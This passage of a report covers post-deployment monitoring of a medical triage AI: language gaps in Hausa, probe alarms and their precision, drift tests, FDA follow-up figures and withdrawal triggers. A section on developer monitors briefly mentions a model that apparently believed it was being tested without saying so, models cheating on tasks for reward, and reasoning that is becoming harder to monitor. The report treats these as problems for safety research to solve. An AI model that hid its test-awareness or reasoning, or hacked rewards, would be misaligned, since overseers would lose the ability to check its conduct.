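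Five small models that a clinic can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Basu and colleagues used in their triage study, fell furthest, from 1.83 to −0.33. A much larger Google Gemini model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Two of the small models had extra medical training but did no better in Hausa than the others. Some failures were obvious, as when Llama 3.1 8B replied in Swahili. Other answers were fluent but wrong, and a patient is more likely to act on those.

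The study is small. Its published averages are consistent only if the Gemini model answered four questions in each language, all about tuberculosis. On those questions the small models' scores fell from 1.60 to 0.05, so the contrast remains, but it is based on very few answers. The raters had no clinical qualifications and often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

Gabriel and colleagues argue that a safety claim may not apply to a product if the tests never covered the language or the compression level in use. Their results support this for language but can't show the effect of compression, because they ran all five small models in compressed form and tested no model both with and without compression. Still, a developer who has validated a probe only on the full model has no evidence yet about the compressed one.

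The study scored answers, not activations, so it doesn't show whether a probe would still detect emergencies in Hausa. Even if the probe did, the alarm would need to catch many more bad replies. A developer expanding to a new language should also test real messages, because translation can introduce errors into test cases. One of the Hausa questions, for example, used a Yoruba term for a herbal remedy, and some models misunderstood it.

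### Running a probe as a live monitor

Suppose a practice wants a simpler monitor than the invented alarm, one that flags every message containing a hazard, regardless of the assistant's reply. The developer first sets the cut-off for flagging, using labelled messages from the place where the monitor will run. When Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes to find personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten, it also used data from the running service. It could train the probes only on synthetic data, to protect customers' privacy, so it compared the candidate probes on real data.

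When a message scores above the cut-off, the software holds the reply until a nurse has read both the message and the reply. How many messages the nurse must read depends heavily on how common hazards are. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 6% contain a hazard, as in the real messages that Basu and colleagues used. Suppose also that the monitor's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a figure invented for this example.

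| | Hazard | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 94 | 148 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 846 | 852 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Only 54 of the 148 alarms, or 36%, are right. In general, if p is the share of messages with a hazard,

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

In the full set of 400 cases that Basu and colleagues used, 36% contained a hazard. With that mix, 84% of the monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with 8% at a practice where only 1% of messages contained a hazard. The share of correct alarms therefore needs to be recalculated for each new population, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the nurses wanted at least half the alarms to be correct when 6% of messages contained a hazard, the monitor would need a specificity of about 94%.

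*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis warning system that more than half of American hospitals had installed. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients.

Staff also have to read some messages that the monitor didn't flag, to learn what it misses. In the example, 6 of the 852 unflagged messages contain a hazard. A nurse who read 100 of them at random would find no hazards about half the time. Reading 500 would turn up three or four on average if sensitivity were still 90%, and about ten if it had dropped to 70%. Reading more of the messages that scored just below the cut-off finds misses faster, but the random sample has to continue because some hazards will score near zero.

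The developer uses these labels to recalibrate, which may mean moving the cut-off or refitting the probe. Refitting should include messages the probe did not flag, because the flagged ones contain only hazards it already detects. A new cut-off changes the product, so the developer should test it on messages that were not used to choose it.

Labels are easiest to collect during a limited rollout, while a nurse reads every draft. Once the practices end that check, they collect far fewer labels and depend more on the monitor. They should agree beforehand who will read the random sample, and pay for that time.

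*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift and the system's stability, and the organisations using a product responsible for checking whether it is safe in their own workflow. Neither can rely on complaints and incident reports alone. Separate data systems may also keep a developer from seeing what happened at each site.

### Telling a decline from chance

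*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) proposes treating monitoring as a series of statistical tests. It covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk and excludes language models, but most of its reasoning also applies to a probe used as an alarm.

A change in the data doesn't always lower performance. The patients or equipment may change, the condition may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, or the right answer for the same patient may change. A hospital can look for changes in patients or equipment without any labels, by comparing this month's activations with a stored reference set. This is probably the most practical use of internal measurements after release. But a large difference doesn't prove that the replies got worse, and activations can't reveal a change in the right answer.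 When the Australian guideline on rheumatic fever shortened preventive treatment, a model giving the old advice became wrong without any change in its activations.

To test for a fall in performance, the hospital sets a tolerance τ in advance. With M₀ as performance before release and M₁ as performance now, it starts by assuming that

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

and acts if the data make this implausible. Suppose the triage alarm caught 63 of 70 missed emergencies before release and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. If it later catches 40 of 60, or 67%, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the true fall were 10 points. The hospital should act. If it had found only 18 missed emergencies and the alarm had caught 12, the rate would be the same but the figure would be about 13%, and most statisticians would not call that a clear decline.

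So a hospital that collects few labels will rarely have to act. For a product that can miss heart attacks, a regulator could instead require the developer to show that the fall is smaller than 10 points. With only 18 cases, the developer couldn't show this and would have to label more messages or bring back the nurse's check.

Averages can hide a decline in one group of patients, so Dolin and colleagues also want tests by subgroup, with corrections for running many tests at once.

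### Monitors at AI developers

Companies that train general-purpose models have more experience monitoring activations than medical developers do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

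Anthropic's production monitors now use the output of tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, not accurate descriptions, so a description can sound sensible and still be wrong. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked this with other methods. Anthropic also used the tool to find the training data that had made an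 early version of the model answer English questions in other languages.

Probes are simpler and take less compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on a task to earn a reward.

None of these monitors checks medical advice. But Anthropic can read every activation in its own models and has a team to do so. If its tools can't yet be its main defence, a small triage company will struggle to justify using a probe as the only safeguard against bad replies reaching patients.

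### Keeping some tests out of training

When developers optimise a model for a measurement, the measurement can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Choosing the version with the best probe result also optimises for the probe, even if the developers never used it in training.

Regulators should therefore keep some tests out of training. They could keep back a set of messages the developer has never seen and, if they have access to the model, ask an outside team to fit a second probe. The developer should learn only whether the product passed, because detailed scores would let it adjust the product to those messages over several attempts. Regulators would also have to replace the messages from time to time.

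The same problem can affect a live monitor. If the developer trains the assistant on flagged messages until the alarms stop, a drop in alarms is no longer evidence of fewer hazards. A practice would then have to rely on its random sample of unflagged messages to find out whether hazards remain, so neither the practice nor the developer should treat a low alarm count as a target.

### How often anyone follows up

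Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. The documents for 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study after release. Dolin and colleagues describe the same 9% as devices with a surveillance plan, which is weaker than a study. Some companies may also have run studies that their public documents don't mention.

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and only 3 (0.2%) to a trial that evaluated outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This doesn't show that follow-up fell from 9.0% to 2.5%, because the 9.0% figure counts studies mentioned in FDA documents, not registered trials. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614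 entries on FDA's list by June 2026, so the list has more than doubled since the 9.0% figure.

Few devices have caused known problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared by July 2023, found reports of harm or malfunction after release for 5.2% and recalls for 5.8%. These rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. However, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that FDA's database of such reports has many missing, vague or inaccurate entries and omits risks from a model's training data. A patient whose emergency the assistant missed may also never learn that the software was at fault. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 950 devices in which nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which is a good reason to monitor devices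 most closely during that year.

### Planned changes

A developer who had to ask FDA's permission for every update might leave a known fault in place. A predetermined change control plan avoids this. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. If FDA authorises the plan with the product, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* recounts that FDA's 2021 action plan linked such plans to manufacturers' monitoring of products in real use.

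Few developers use these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them reported for 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, and suggests that manufacturers are still unsure how to implement them.

For the triage assistant, a plan might let the developer retrain the model and refit the probe, as long as the new alarm still meets its original limits when tested on newly collected messages. The plan should also require the developer to repeat the tests of the replies, because a stable probe score can't yet replace those tests. Adding Spanish would probably require a new submission because it changes who uses the product.

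### Triggers for withdrawal

Konrad and colleagues want a written plan before release that sets thresholds, lists the incidents that trigger a response, names the person who decides, and limits the time allowed for acting. Without one, a company that has just signed up 50 practices will find reasons to delay acting on a problem. The invented assistant's file might include the following.

| Trigger | Who decides | Response |
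|---|---|---|
| A patient comes to serious harm after advice that wasn't urgent enough | The practices' clinical safety officer | A nurse reads every draft again from the same day |
| More than 5% of emergencies in the latest sample received such advice | The clinical safety officer | Switch off the drafts within 24 hours |
| Flagged messages wait longer than ten minutes on three days in a month | The practice manager | Add staff within a week, or limit the hours when the assistant runs |
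| Activations differ clearly from the reference set | The developer's safety lead | Physicians label a new sample within two weeks |

The change in activations gets the mildest response because it may be harmless, for example if a flu outbreak has changed what patients write about. If the new labels show worse advice, the 5% limit applies.

Someone also has to answer the messages when the assistant is off. The 12 practices receive 10,000 messages a month between them, or about 28 a day each. A practice that has cut its reception staff since installing the assistant may be unable to answer that many, and its managers will then be tempted to keep a faulty product running. The practices should therefore rehearse a day without the assistant before a fault forces them to turn it off.
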